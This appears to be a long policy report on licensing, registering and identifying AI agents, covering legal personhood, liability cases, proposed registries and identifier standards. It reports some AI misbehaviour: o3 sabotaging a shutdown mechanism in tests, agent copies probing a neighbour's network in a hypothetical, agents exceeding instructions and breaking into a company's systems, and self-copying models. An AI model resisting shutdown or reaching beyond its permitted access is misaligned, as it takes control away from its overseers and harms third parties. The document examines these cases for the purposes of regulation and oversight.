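Delaware's draft would let an AI agent run a company, but the state would still deal with the company's owner. Many lawyers would stop there, and some would not go that far. One group thinks a license for the agent is unnecessary, because the people and companies behind it can hold the license and pay for harm. Another thinks any legal status for agents is dangerous. Writers in both groups still want governments to register agents. They mainly object to the strongest version of "in its own name", in which the agent is a legal person.

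### The people who act for idols and rivers

Indian courts treat a Hindu temple's deity as a legal person that can own land and go to court. In 1988 the Indian government represented the god Shiva in a British court to get back an idol, the Pathur Nataraja, according to The Caravan's *False Idols*. One argument in the case was that a deity remains a legal person no matter how long its idol has been buried.

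The deity's legal status has little effect without people to act for it. A manager called a shebait looks after the deity's property and brings its lawsuits, and a court can remove a shebait who misuses the money. When India's Supreme Court awarded the disputed land at Ayodhya to a deity in 2019, it told the government to set up a trust to manage the site. *Juristic Personhood and Property* (Singh, 2025) links the idol's personhood in that case to the governance of Hindu property.

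The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question or prosecute, and replace. The abstract of her 2026 paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, covers Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers. New Zealand's Whanganui River, for example, became a legal person in 2017. Two people act for it, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river.

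Unlike an idol, which has legal status but does nothing by itself, an AI agent can make deals and move money but has no legal status. Sometimes there is also no officeholder.

Rajagopalan thinks personhood would not fill that vacancy. On its own, she writes, it would supply "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". The caption is the part of a lawsuit that names the parties, so a victim could name the agent as the defendant but would have nobody to question, no money to collect and no way to make the agent stop.

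But few supporters of personhood want it on its own. Leibo and colleagues would require some agents to hold capital or insurance, and the A-corp has human owners. Her objection is strongest against a law that grants personhood and leaves such requirements for later.

She sorts agents by who is behind them:

- One firm builds and deploys the agent, as Character Technologies did with Emilie.
- The developer and the deployer are separate but known, as with a bank's customer-service agent.
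- Nobody can identify a developer or deployer. Leibo's agent that keeps running after its owner dies could end up here.

Rajagopalan tests each situation against five kinds of liability: agency law, product liability, enterprise liability (which makes a business pay for harm its activities cause), negligence and strict liability. All five fail when nobody can identify the people behind the agent, because even strict liability needs somebody to hold liable.

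She proposes six layers of rules instead of personhood, borrowed from aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life, and suspension. American trucking already combines most of them. A company that hauls ordinary freight for hire between states registers with the Department of Transportation, displays its number on its trucks and carries at least $750,000 of liability insurance. If the insurance lapses, the government can withdraw the company's permission to operate.

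Rajagopalan's plan is therefore compatible with the two milder versions of licensing an agent in its own name. A regulator could list the agent and suspend its activities, as long as a person or company is accountable for it.

### Controls in the software

A shop can also limit an agent without a regulator's help. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as a broker who buys for a client, to identify harms that engineering should prevent. They disagree with scholars who want to treat AI agents like human agents, because AI agents are software and incentives and penalties designed for people are the wrong tools for them.

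Their main tool is the application programming interface, or API, the set of requests that one program accepts from another. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain has worried that an agent might order a thousand pizzas. A pizza chain could set its API to reject any order of more than twenty, whatever the agent's reasons. A human assistant who made the same mistake might learn of the limit only afterwards, from their employer.

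An API would do less to protect against users who give an agent harmful instructions, such as posting 100,000 false claims about a politician under invented names. For that, Desai and Riedl rely on alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse such requests. They find that this training doesn't teach models the duties a human agent owes a client, to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they want developers to add them. An AI travel agent that steered its user to hotels that paid its developer would violate those duties.

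If Desai and Riedl are right, threatening an agent with the loss of its license makes little sense. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also doubts that the usual remedies suit software, arguing that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work badly on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. He concludes that the law and the technology both need new infrastructure, while Desai and Riedl think existing tools can be enough if alignment keeps improving.

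One practical problem with relying on APIs is that agents can avoid them. Kolt notes that in January 2025 OpenAI's first agent, Operator, already typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser like a person. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes a lawsuit in which a large online marketplace accused the developer of an AI browser agent of disguising the agent's activity as human browsing. A federal court ordered the agent to stay out of the marketplace and rejected, for now, the argument that an agent automatically shares its user's permission to enter. The order is on hold during an appeal. A shop can set rules for agents only if it can tell which visitors are agents, and a register would help with that.

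### Defendants who blame the AI

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, contrary to the airline's policy. When he sought the money, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as evidence that companies answer for the automated agents they deploy.

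California wrote this idea into law in 2025. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to Baker McKenzie, defendants can still contest what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much of the fault belongs to others. For example, a developer could show that a customer had disabled the agent's safety checks.

A company that cannot say "the AI did it" may instead raise a foreseeability defense, arguing that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. Blycha and colleagues answer that the law requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen. Since there are now published cases of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, a deployer ought to expect more of them. This argument is convincing for familiar failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's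 records, but less so for new kinds of harm.

Under a narrower Utah rule in effect since 2024, a business accused of violating the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or did the act. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a bill under which AI would not be considered a person and could not be used to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

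A licensed agent would tempt its developer to repeat Air Canada's argument. California's law would block the simplest version, that the agent was a licensed practitioner acting on its own. But the developer might still be able to tell the jury that a state board had examined the agent, as evidence that the developer had been careful.

Contracts are less difficult. Under a federal law from 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" made it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Courts still have to decide when it is, but a user can be bound by her agent's deal without the agent having any legal status.

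States can also sue developers directly. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The complaint followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents.

### Registering agents as property

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues published the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a proposed registry in which AI agents are property. It registers each agent as a "legal object" tied to at least one identified legal person, so an agent without a responsible person or company cannot be registered.

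When one company's agent contacts another's, existing technical protocols can confirm that the agent is what it appears to be and that someone gave it access. They cannot show who is legally responsible for the agent, or whether the person who authorized it had the right to do so.

AULA attaches "smart legal instruments" to each entry. These are legal terms, partly written as code and cryptographically linked to the agent, that software evaluates when the agent acts. An instrument can include the legislation and court decisions that apply to the act. It can also limit how long the agent's authority lasts, and the responsible person can end that authority early through a "legal kill switch".

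Suppose a furniture company registers an agent to book trucks, with authority until the end of March. A trucking firm's software accepts the agent's request in February and refuses the same request in April. An unregistered agent would be refused at any time, because under the proposal organizations would admit only registered agents and governments would require registration to take part in the economy.

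This resembles the A-corp's registry, and either could include a license. But the A-corp is a legal person, while under AULA the agent remains an object that someone else is responsible for.

AULA is still a design, and its authors list testing it in practice among their open questions. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach also proposes a register, because he thinks tort, contract and agency law cannot work without some way to identify responsible actors, trace the cause of harm and establish who authorized the agent. He adds that money must be available to settle disputes where transactions or serious risks are involved.

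### When nobody checks the register

A register can only deal with an ownerless agent if the platforms the agent uses check it. AULA can keep such an agent away from every bank, shop and trucking firm that refuses unregistered agents. It cannot stop the agent from using a platform that takes cryptocurrency from anyone, and it cannot provide a responsible owner when the original one has died or never gave a name.

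Hu and Rong (2026) explain in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* why cooperation may be lacking. Every major framework for governing AI assumes that the law can compel a developer, deployer or operator. They describe six layers at which an AI system can lose such an identifiable party: the model, its training, the computing power, the "harness" (the code that lets a model use tools), identity and ownership. An agent might run a freely downloadable model on computers rented from strangers, identify itself only by a cryptographic key, and belong to a changing group of anonymous token holders. A court might still be able to find someone if only one of these choices were made, but together they can produce what Hu and Rong call a "governance vacuum".

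Blycha and colleagues recognize this difficulty and list participants outside the framework among AULA's limits. They warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could cause broad economic instability if governments act too slowly. They cite October 2026 research from the AI developer Anthropic suggesting that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data center.

Licensing the agent in its own name would not solve this either. An agent that never applied for a license has no license to revoke, and a platform that ignores a register of owners would presumably ignore a register of licensed agents too. Rajagopalan's six layers also depend on someone refusing to deal with agents that lack them.

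### The "rights monster"

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, think legal status would make the problem worse. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they consider two reasons for making something a legal person. Humans are "natural" persons, whose rights come from what they are, while companies are "juristic" persons, which have rights because those rights are useful.

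They argue that AI is not a natural person because that status requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good or bad. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all, and that any consciousness these networks did have would be the wrong kind, partly because they now work as swarms of copies.

This argument has little bearing on licensing. The medical proposals would license AI because it can do useful work, and none of them depends on AI having feelings.

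Hoel and Aguirre's argument about juristic persons matters more. They think that almost any rights for AI would lead to further ones, until humans had lost control. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) argues that rights exist to free their holders from control, that people see a person in an AI much more easily than in a company, and that an AI can argue for its own rights. Companies have also gained many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. Hoel says that an AI running a company would inherit all of them, and he calls Delaware's plan a shortcut to that result.

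Saying that an AI manager would "inherit" a company's rights overstates the worry, because those rights belong to the company, not to its chief executive. Under Delaware's draft, the owner would also keep control of lawsuits and could close the company. But an AI manager could still use some of the company's powers, including spending its money. The worry is more realistic for companies whose owners pay no attention and might let this happen.

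There is some historical evidence against the slippery slope. American courts let people sue ships without giving ships a right to sue. In 2018 a lawyer argued before India's Supreme Court that a Hindu deity had constitutional rights. The only justice who addressed the claim said that having certain legal rights did not give the deity constitutional ones. Hoel could reply that ships and idols can't write their own legal briefs or campaign for their cause.

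In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre recommend that humans keep control of AI systems. They want AIs to be registered and to make decisions that people can read in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. They also want developers to prefer neural networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. The register is compatible with AULA and with Rajagopalan's plan. Requiring human control would rule out an A-corp or a Delaware AI company whose owner left every decision to the agent.

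### Could a regulator still switch it off?

Some AI safety researchers fear that an AI with rights could resist a shutdown in court. A license raises a smaller version of this problem. In the United States, a doctor or driver is generally entitled to notice and a hearing before the state permanently takes away their license, and an agent that owned its license might claim the same protection.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, respond to this fear, which they attribute to Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark. They consider the hardest case, an AI that the law treats as a natural person with something like a right to go on existing. They argue that under American rules for balancing rights, a regulator could still suspend it to protect people from catastrophe, as long as someone stored its weights and current state and kept reviewing whether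 the suspension was necessary. Permanently deleting it would be harder to justify.

If that is right, a license alone would not prevent suspension, since the right to keep a license is much weaker than a right to exist. But their argument is about what courts should allow, and a lawsuit could still delay a regulator who had to act within hours.

Salib and Goldstein take the opposite view from Hoel and Aguirre. They want AIs to have something to lose, and in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) they argue that basic private-law rights for AI would make humans safer and are a prerequisite for further regulation.

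### A faceless defendant

Pope Leo XIV raised a moral objection to rights or legal personhood for AI on October 30, 2026, in an address to AI scientists and others at a meeting organized by the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)* (Leo XIV, 2026), he said that machines are tools, not persons. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who attended, reprints the English text. In it, the pope warns that granting AI rights or legal personhood risks "obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". He also called for shared standards, independent oversight and clear ways to hold people accountable.

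The signatories of the 2018 European open letter had a similar worry about manufacturers. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Pasquale, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk write that the closest model for robot rights is the rights of corporations, which have helped businesses at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. They expect robot rights to protect the AI industry from legal accountability in the same way.

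AI companies already look for ways to avoid liability. In a Florida lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy, Character.AI argued that users had a constitutional right to receive its chatbot's words as speech, and that product liability law didn't apply because it offered a service. Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument in May 2025. According to *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026), OpenAI has also made a free speech argument in a suit over a teenager's death. Legal status for agents would give such companies another argument to try.

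However, keeping the license with a company does not guarantee that victims will have a person to confront. A company can be bankrupt, as Character Technologies is, or owned by other companies that nobody can trace. The pope's objection supports the stricter rule that a human, not just a company, must answer for each agent.

### What state law already forbids

Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that prohibit AI personhood, including Idaho, North Dakota and Utah. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota changed its general definition of "person" in 2023 to exclude AI. Utah's 2024 law forbids any governmental entity from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI.

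None of these laws stops AI from doing licensed work. Utah bars AI personhood but still lets Doctronic's chatbot renew prescriptions, because the state's agreement is with the company.

Other states restrict the titles AI can use. A California law in force since January 2026 lets health licensing boards act against companies whose AI uses terms that falsely imply a health care license, or that imply advice comes from a licensed human. Oregon forbids any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using titles such as registered nurse. Nevada forbids AI providers from presenting their systems as therapists, psychiatrists or doctors who offer mental health care, and bars AI systems designed to provide that care.

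Emilie's claim to be a psychiatrist would probably have been enough to violate California's and Nevada's laws. Pennsylvania had to argue instead that the company was practicing medicine. A title law would also apply to whoever buys Character.AI, and the state wouldn't have to prove that the buyer practices medicine.

The table shows how these laws would affect each version of an agent license.

| State law | Register links the agent to a responsible person | Regulator can suspend the agent itself | Agent owns the license |
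|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho: no personhood for AI | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| North Dakota: "person" excludes AI | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked where only a "person" can hold the license |
| Utah: government may not grant or recognize AI personhood | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| California: no false claims of a health license | Allowed | Allowed | Not blocked by this law, but the agent could not pass as a licensed human |
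| Oregon: no nursing titles for nonhumans | Allowed without a nursing title | Allowed without a nursing title | Not blocked by this law, but without a nursing title |
| Nevada: no AI mental health care | Blocked for that care | Blocked for that care | Blocked for that care |

A state legislature can later repeal its ban on AI personhood or make an exception for a new kind of license. The bans also don't address companies that an AI runs. If a Delaware company run by an AI applied to sell insurance in Idaho, the applicant would be the company, which is already a legal person, so Idaho's ban would probably not apply. Idaho could still reject the application under its insurance rules, for example because no licensed human was responsible for the company's compliance.

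## Which agent would hold the license

A medical board that suspends a doctor knows whom it has suspended, because she has one body, can work in only one hospital at a time, and is the person who took the examination. Even with people, it can be unclear who did something. Arbel and colleagues describe a Brazilian court that ordered two identical twins to both pay child support, because a DNA test could not show which was the father and neither would admit it. This kind of confusion would be routine with AI agents.

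Suppose a company sells an agent that buys insurance for small shops, and the law requires the agent to have a license. The company has 10,000 customers, each with its own instance that remembers the shop's affairs. All the instances run on one model, which the company rents from a developer and updates every Monday. One instance cancels a bakery's fire policy to switch to a cheaper one, but never buys the new one. The bakery burns down, and six weeks later a complaint reaches the state insurance commissioner. What should the commissioner suspend?

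Several features of software make this hard to answer:

- Copies. The other 9,999 instances started out identical to the bakery's and may make the same mistake.
- Swarms. The bakery's instance may have started five helpers to compare quotes and fill in forms, some of them on other companies' models, and shut them down minutes later.
- Merged outputs. Another instance may have combined the helpers' answers into a decision that none of them had proposed.
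- Instructions. The company gives every instance standing instructions, and the baker adds her own. A single changed sentence can alter what an agent does while the model stays the same.
- Memory. The instance has read months of the baker's email, and something in it may have led the agent to cancel first and buy later.
- Updates. By the time the complaint arrives, the company has replaced the version that canceled the policy six times.

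Arbel and colleagues make the same point with a story in which seventeen copies of an agent speed up a home internet connection. Three months later, the FBI comes to the door because the network has been using a defense contractor's wifi. The name in the logs is "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims, and the helper agents that probed the nearby networks no longer exist.

The commissioner also can't learn much about the other instances from a single failure. Suppose the instances each handle five policies a week, or 300,000 in total over six weeks. If they all share a flaw that causes a failure once in 300,000 policies, they will probably have about one failure in that time. A one-off problem in the baker's email would also cause one failure. Aviation regulators faced a similar uncertainty when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. They grounded every plane of that type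 only after a second crash the following March, and the cause turned out to be flight-control software that all of them carried.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues describe two kinds of identity that the law might need to establish. Thin identity ties each of an AI's actions to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity distinguishes one AI actor from another, so that a penalty falls on the one that made the decision.

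Thin identity is easy to establish in the bakery case because the baker has a contract with the company. It would be harder if a fraudster's agent had posed as the company's agent, and starting a new instance takes far less effort than stealing a person's identity.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is not enough, partly because the people behind an agent may be dead, abroad or broke. Their main reason is that even when those people are rich and easy to find, nobody can predict or watch every decision an agent makes, and trying to would defeat the purpose of having one. They compare holding only those people responsible to a legal system that could punish only Walmart when an employee went on a murderous rampage. Walmart might have been careless in hiring him, but he could have prevented the killings simply by not committing them. They argue that the law therefore also needs a way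 to penalize the agent, which requires telling agents apart.

They define a single agent by its goals, not by its hardware or code. In their example, nobody can tell the twins Anna and Betty apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one person and punish both. Similarly, if all 10,000 insurance agents pursue one shared goal, suspending the bakery's instance leaves 9,999 others pursuing it.

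It is hard to tell whether two instances count as one agent, because they can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers cannot yet read goals reliably from a model's internal numbers. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told that the machine held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But adding one sentence to the prompt changed the behavior, so a regulator could hardly use it to decide which instances count as one agent. The o3 model is also several generations old.

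The A-corp, a proposed company run by AIs, is meant to avoid this problem. The AIs that control its money have a reason to share access only with AIs that share their goals. A-corps that choose badly will waste their assets and close. Over time, each surviving A-corp should act like a single agent with consistent goals, whatever is running inside it.

That may be a reasonable forecast for a mature market, but a licensing board has to decide on the first day whom it is licensing. The board may also not need thick identity. A regulator can ground an airplane to prevent a crash without considering the plane's goals. Thick identity matters if a license is meant to give the agent something to lose, but a regulator who wants to keep a dangerous system away from the public only has to identify the dangerous part. Even Arbel and colleagues' licensing example, in which the firm behind the agent holds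 the license, needs only thin identity.

### Four possible license holders

The commissioner could attach the license to the model version, to the product the company sells, to a single instance, or to a digital certificate that a company holds and its agents must present when they act. The table shows what suspending the license would do in the bakery case under each option, assuming that other businesses rent the same model.

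| License attached to | Suspension stops | Suspension misses | Suspension wrongly sweeps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Every agent still running the version that canceled the policy | The company's current agents, which are six updates ahead | Other firms' agents on that version, such as a language tutor |
| Deployed product | All 10,000 insurance agents, whatever their version | A rival's insurance agent with the same flaw in its model | 9,999 customers, if the fault lay in the baker's email |
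| Single instance | The bakery's agent | The other 9,999, if they share the flaw, and any fresh copy | Almost nobody |
| Certificate held by a company | Everything the company's agents try to sign | The same agent under another company's certificate | The company's unrelated agents, such as one that runs its payroll |

Among the medical proposals, Bressman and his coauthors would license the base model, while Bergman would license a system in one setting. A license for the base model makes sense if the danger comes from the model's knowledge. But much of the insurance agent's behavior comes from the company's instructions and from the tools that let it cancel policies, neither of which is part of the model.

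Licensing each instance would require 10,000 licenses for one service, plus one for every helper, even those that exist for only a few seconds. The commissioner could not examine each instance separately. Licensing them individually would also do nothing about a fault they all share, which is the kind that could hurt the most people.

A certificate works well for tracing responsibility, because a court can find the company that holds it whatever software the company uses. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei to create companies of this kind. However, the certificate does not show that the company's agent is competent, because it stays valid when the company switches agents. The regulator could limit the damage from a suspension by recording a separate permission for each kind of work, so that a company that lost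 its permission for insurance work could still run its payroll.

For most purposes the deployed product is the best choice of the four. It includes the model, the instructions and the tools, so the commissioner can test them together, and it is what the baker bought. Utah has in effect chosen it for its prescribing pilots. However, companies decide what counts as a product. A firm could sell its insurance agent under five names and lose the license for only one, or put a harmless scheduling tool under the same name to make a suspension look excessive.

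In the United States, an airplane's manufacturer gets a certificate for the design, each plane has its own airworthiness certificate, and the airline needs permission to operate. The regulator can therefore respond differently to a faulty part in one plane, a flaw in the design or a careless airline, depending on what an investigation finds. A regulator of AI agents could do something similar by licensing the product in the company's name and requiring records of the model version and instance behind each action.

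### Identifiers for agents

Keeping such records requires a way to name an instance. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) gave this idea its standard form in *IDs for AI Systems*. They compare an instance's ID to an airplane's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance and incident history. The ID includes a unique string, which could combine a code for the system with a code for the instance. The string is linked to facts such as documentation of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

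In the bakery case, the insurer would have logged the ID when the policy was canceled. The commissioner could then find the instance, the version running that week and each helper. If other shops had complained about the same version, the incident database would show it, which would help distinguish a shared flaw from an isolated error.

Chan and colleagues also explain that existing identifiers are too coarse, because a website usually recognizes a user account or an access token, and one account can run many agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that a token issued under OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account, cannot be used to link an agent's activity across businesses or to link helpers to the agent that started them. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving each helper its own ID, with a credential that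 proves which agent created it.

An ID is useful only if nobody can fake it. An attacker might alter a genuine ID on its way to the insurer, write a false one in the company's name, or attach the company's real ID to a different agent. Digital signatures and encrypted connections, which websites already use, guard against much of this, but they cannot show that the information behind an ID is accurate. Chan and colleagues point out that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

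A user could also escape a bad record without forging anything, by pasting the history of an old conversation into a new instance, which would behave much like the old one but have a clean ID. To catch this, the company running the service would have to compare its users' conversations. Chan and colleagues think such comparisons may be justified only where the stakes are high. They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. A licensing system would have to be stricter, at least for licensed work, because an unlicensed agent could otherwise decline to identify itself.

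### Private identifiers that lead to a person

The most recent detailed design comes from an August 2026 workshop that Hadfield and colleagues describe, attended by 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Each agent would register with an outside registry and name the person or company responsible for it. In return it would get a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", a code that, like a license plate, does not itself reveal who that is. A shop would see only the code, but a victim with a valid legal claim could have the registry look up the responsible person or company.

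A business could choose how much to check. It might ignore identity for a small purchase, confirm that a code exists for a larger one, and ask to see the agent's profile before letting it move a large sum. The profile would list the models the agent uses, the tests run on those models, the person the agent acts for, what it may do, and who authorized that. Most of what an insurance commissioner needs, including a license, would fit in that profile.

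The privacy protection makes a regulator's job harder. In existing login systems, a pairwise identifier is different for each business, which keeps businesses from combining their records on one person. If the agent registry worked the same way, two insurers that had trouble with the same agent would not know it was the same one. Only the registry could connect their complaints, so someone would have to require it to. A public record of disciplined agents, like the one Bressman and his coauthors want, would need an identifier that everyone can recognize.

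Hadfield and colleagues also say that an ID system has to handle agents that split into versions, make identical copies or merge, and that last for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They do not explain in detail how it would record a merger. If two registered agents with different owners combine their memories into a third, the registry could list both as parents, but that would not settle which owner is legally responsible for the new agent.

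### What is in use in late 2026

Official work on standards has concentrated on agents inside a single organization. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks some of the questions a licensing board would face, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or an organization. The candidate standards include OAuth and SPIFFE, a system that gives running programs cryptographic identities.

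The project would at first exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. That is a sensible place for an engineering project to start, because a company controls its own agents and the systems they use. But a license would matter in the cases this excludes, such as when an insurer receives a request from a stranger's agent.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session on November 10, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned. Drawing on the comments, NIST warned that many of the problems with agents "have plagued identity management systems for decades" and urged developers to build on existing standards. In late October it published a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

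Companies have moved faster than the standards. Nvidia offers a platform that controls an agent's identity, authority and access while it runs, with optional monitoring in the hardware (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*). GLEIF, the foundation behind the international codes that identify companies in financial markets, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for passkeys, are both working on ways to verify agents (McConvey, 2026, *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector*).

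These pieces do not yet form a system that a regulator could use. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that users expect more detailed control over agents than existing infrastructure provides. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government has no unified way to establish the identity of AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Hadfield and colleagues wrote the same month that the infrastructure to identify, track and control agents was still lacking. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, investigators traced them to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues expect that future attacks could be harder to attribute.

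A state that wanted to license agents today could name a company and a product, as Utah does, and require the company to log versions and instances. But it could not count on an insurer, a bank or a pharmacy in another state being able to check those versions and instances.

### When a changed agent needs a new license

A doctor's skills also change after her examination, but usually slowly. A single update to an agent can improve one skill and damage another. If the insurance agent took a test once a year, as Bressman and his coauthors propose for medical AI, its customers would spend 51 weeks of the year using versions that nobody had examined. By the end of a two-year license, the agent could have had more than a hundred updates since it passed.

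Chan and colleagues propose giving a system a new ID, linked to the old one, when the underlying model changes or when a customer trains it further on their own data. An instance that a user saves and reopens would keep its ID. This rule would keep the records accurate, but if every new ID also required a new license, the company would have to apply every week.

An AI could retake a written test each week, since software can finish an exam in an hour. Supervised practice takes much longer. If every update made an AI restart its "residency", or the 250 reviewed prescriptions that Utah requires for each group of drugs, it would never finish.

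The US Food and Drug Administration has a compromise for medical devices. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test and release each one, and assesses the risks. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still need a new review.

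The insurance company's plan might cover new price lists, clearer wording and support for more insurers. Before each release, the agent would have to complete 500 simulated purchases with no gap in coverage. The company would need the commissioner's approval to move to a new generation of the model or give the agent a new power. Suppose the investigation found that an update had let the agent cancel an old policy before the insurer had confirmed the new one. That would be a new power, so the company would have broken its plan, and the commissioner would not need to prove anything about the agent's reasoning.

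This works best for a product with a narrow job, because its maker can list most of the likely changes. Bressman and his coauthors turned to licensing because a general-purpose model has no such list. This is also harder when the company rents its model, since the developer may change the model on its own schedule. The company could promise to test every new version only if its contract guaranteed notice of changes or let it keep using the old version until it finished testing.

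Memory is a further difficulty because it changes the agent between releases. After a year of reading the baker's email, her instance might act quite differently from a new one on the same version, with no update to trigger a review. AULA, the proposed registry that treats agents as property, gives each agent's authority an end date, so someone would at least have to look at the agent again. A regulator could also require the company to run its simulated purchases on a sample of its oldest instances, with their memories in place, as well as on fresh copies.

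## What a licensing test can show about an agent

Suppose the company that sells the AI insurance agent tests it on 500 simulated purchases, and every shop ends up with coverage. An insurance commissioner has to decide how much that proves. Licensing boards have long made the same judgment about people's test results, so the record of human licensing is a useful place to start.

### What exams and licenses do for human professions

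There is some evidence that doctors' exam scores predict how well their patients do. Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) studied about 61,000 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania, all under doctors who had trained abroad. A doctor's score being about 20 points higher on one part of the US licensing exam was associated with a 4% lower risk of death for patients.

That study compares licensed doctors with each other. Whether a license requirement makes a profession better is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed:

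- Midwives: D. Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown and colleagues (2020) used the fact that American states and cities began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Licensing cut deaths of mothers by roughly 7%.
- Dentists: Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient dental licensing. Recruits from the strict states had no better teeth, though dental care there cost more.
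- Home repairs: Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied a large online market for home services. Stricter licensing went with higher prices and less competition, and customers were no more satisfied.

Licensing seems to have helped most where many practitioners had little training, as with midwives in 1900. Stricter rules for an already trained profession helped less. By that reasoning, licensing AI agents would help most in fields where anyone can now use an untested agent.

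Exam scores may not predict an agent's work the way they predict a doctor's. They probably work for doctors because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can reason through a hard case of heart failure can almost certainly also read the label on a pill bottle, but an AI that can reason through the case may not be able to read the label.

### Medical AI on simulated cases

AI already does very well on hard medical cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* in October. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

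The physicians in the new study could use reference materials. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that an earlier version scored up to 85%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that the 21 generalists in that comparison, who scored 19.9%, had worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Those restrictions probably account for some of the earlier gap. The emergency cases are the better guide to a license because a licensed AI would mostly see ordinary illness. The AI's lead on those cases is smaller but still large.

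Simulated cases have known answers and patients who remember all their medicines, while real records are messier. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, also in Science, that included actual emergency department cases. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly identified a patient's history of lupus as the likely cause of heart inflammation. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's output could neither harm nor help them.

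Utah's prescribing pilots come closer to testing autonomous AI on real patients, but physicians were still approving every Doctronic renewal when the state last reported results. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the AI or to a doctor and compared their health some months later would provide better evidence.

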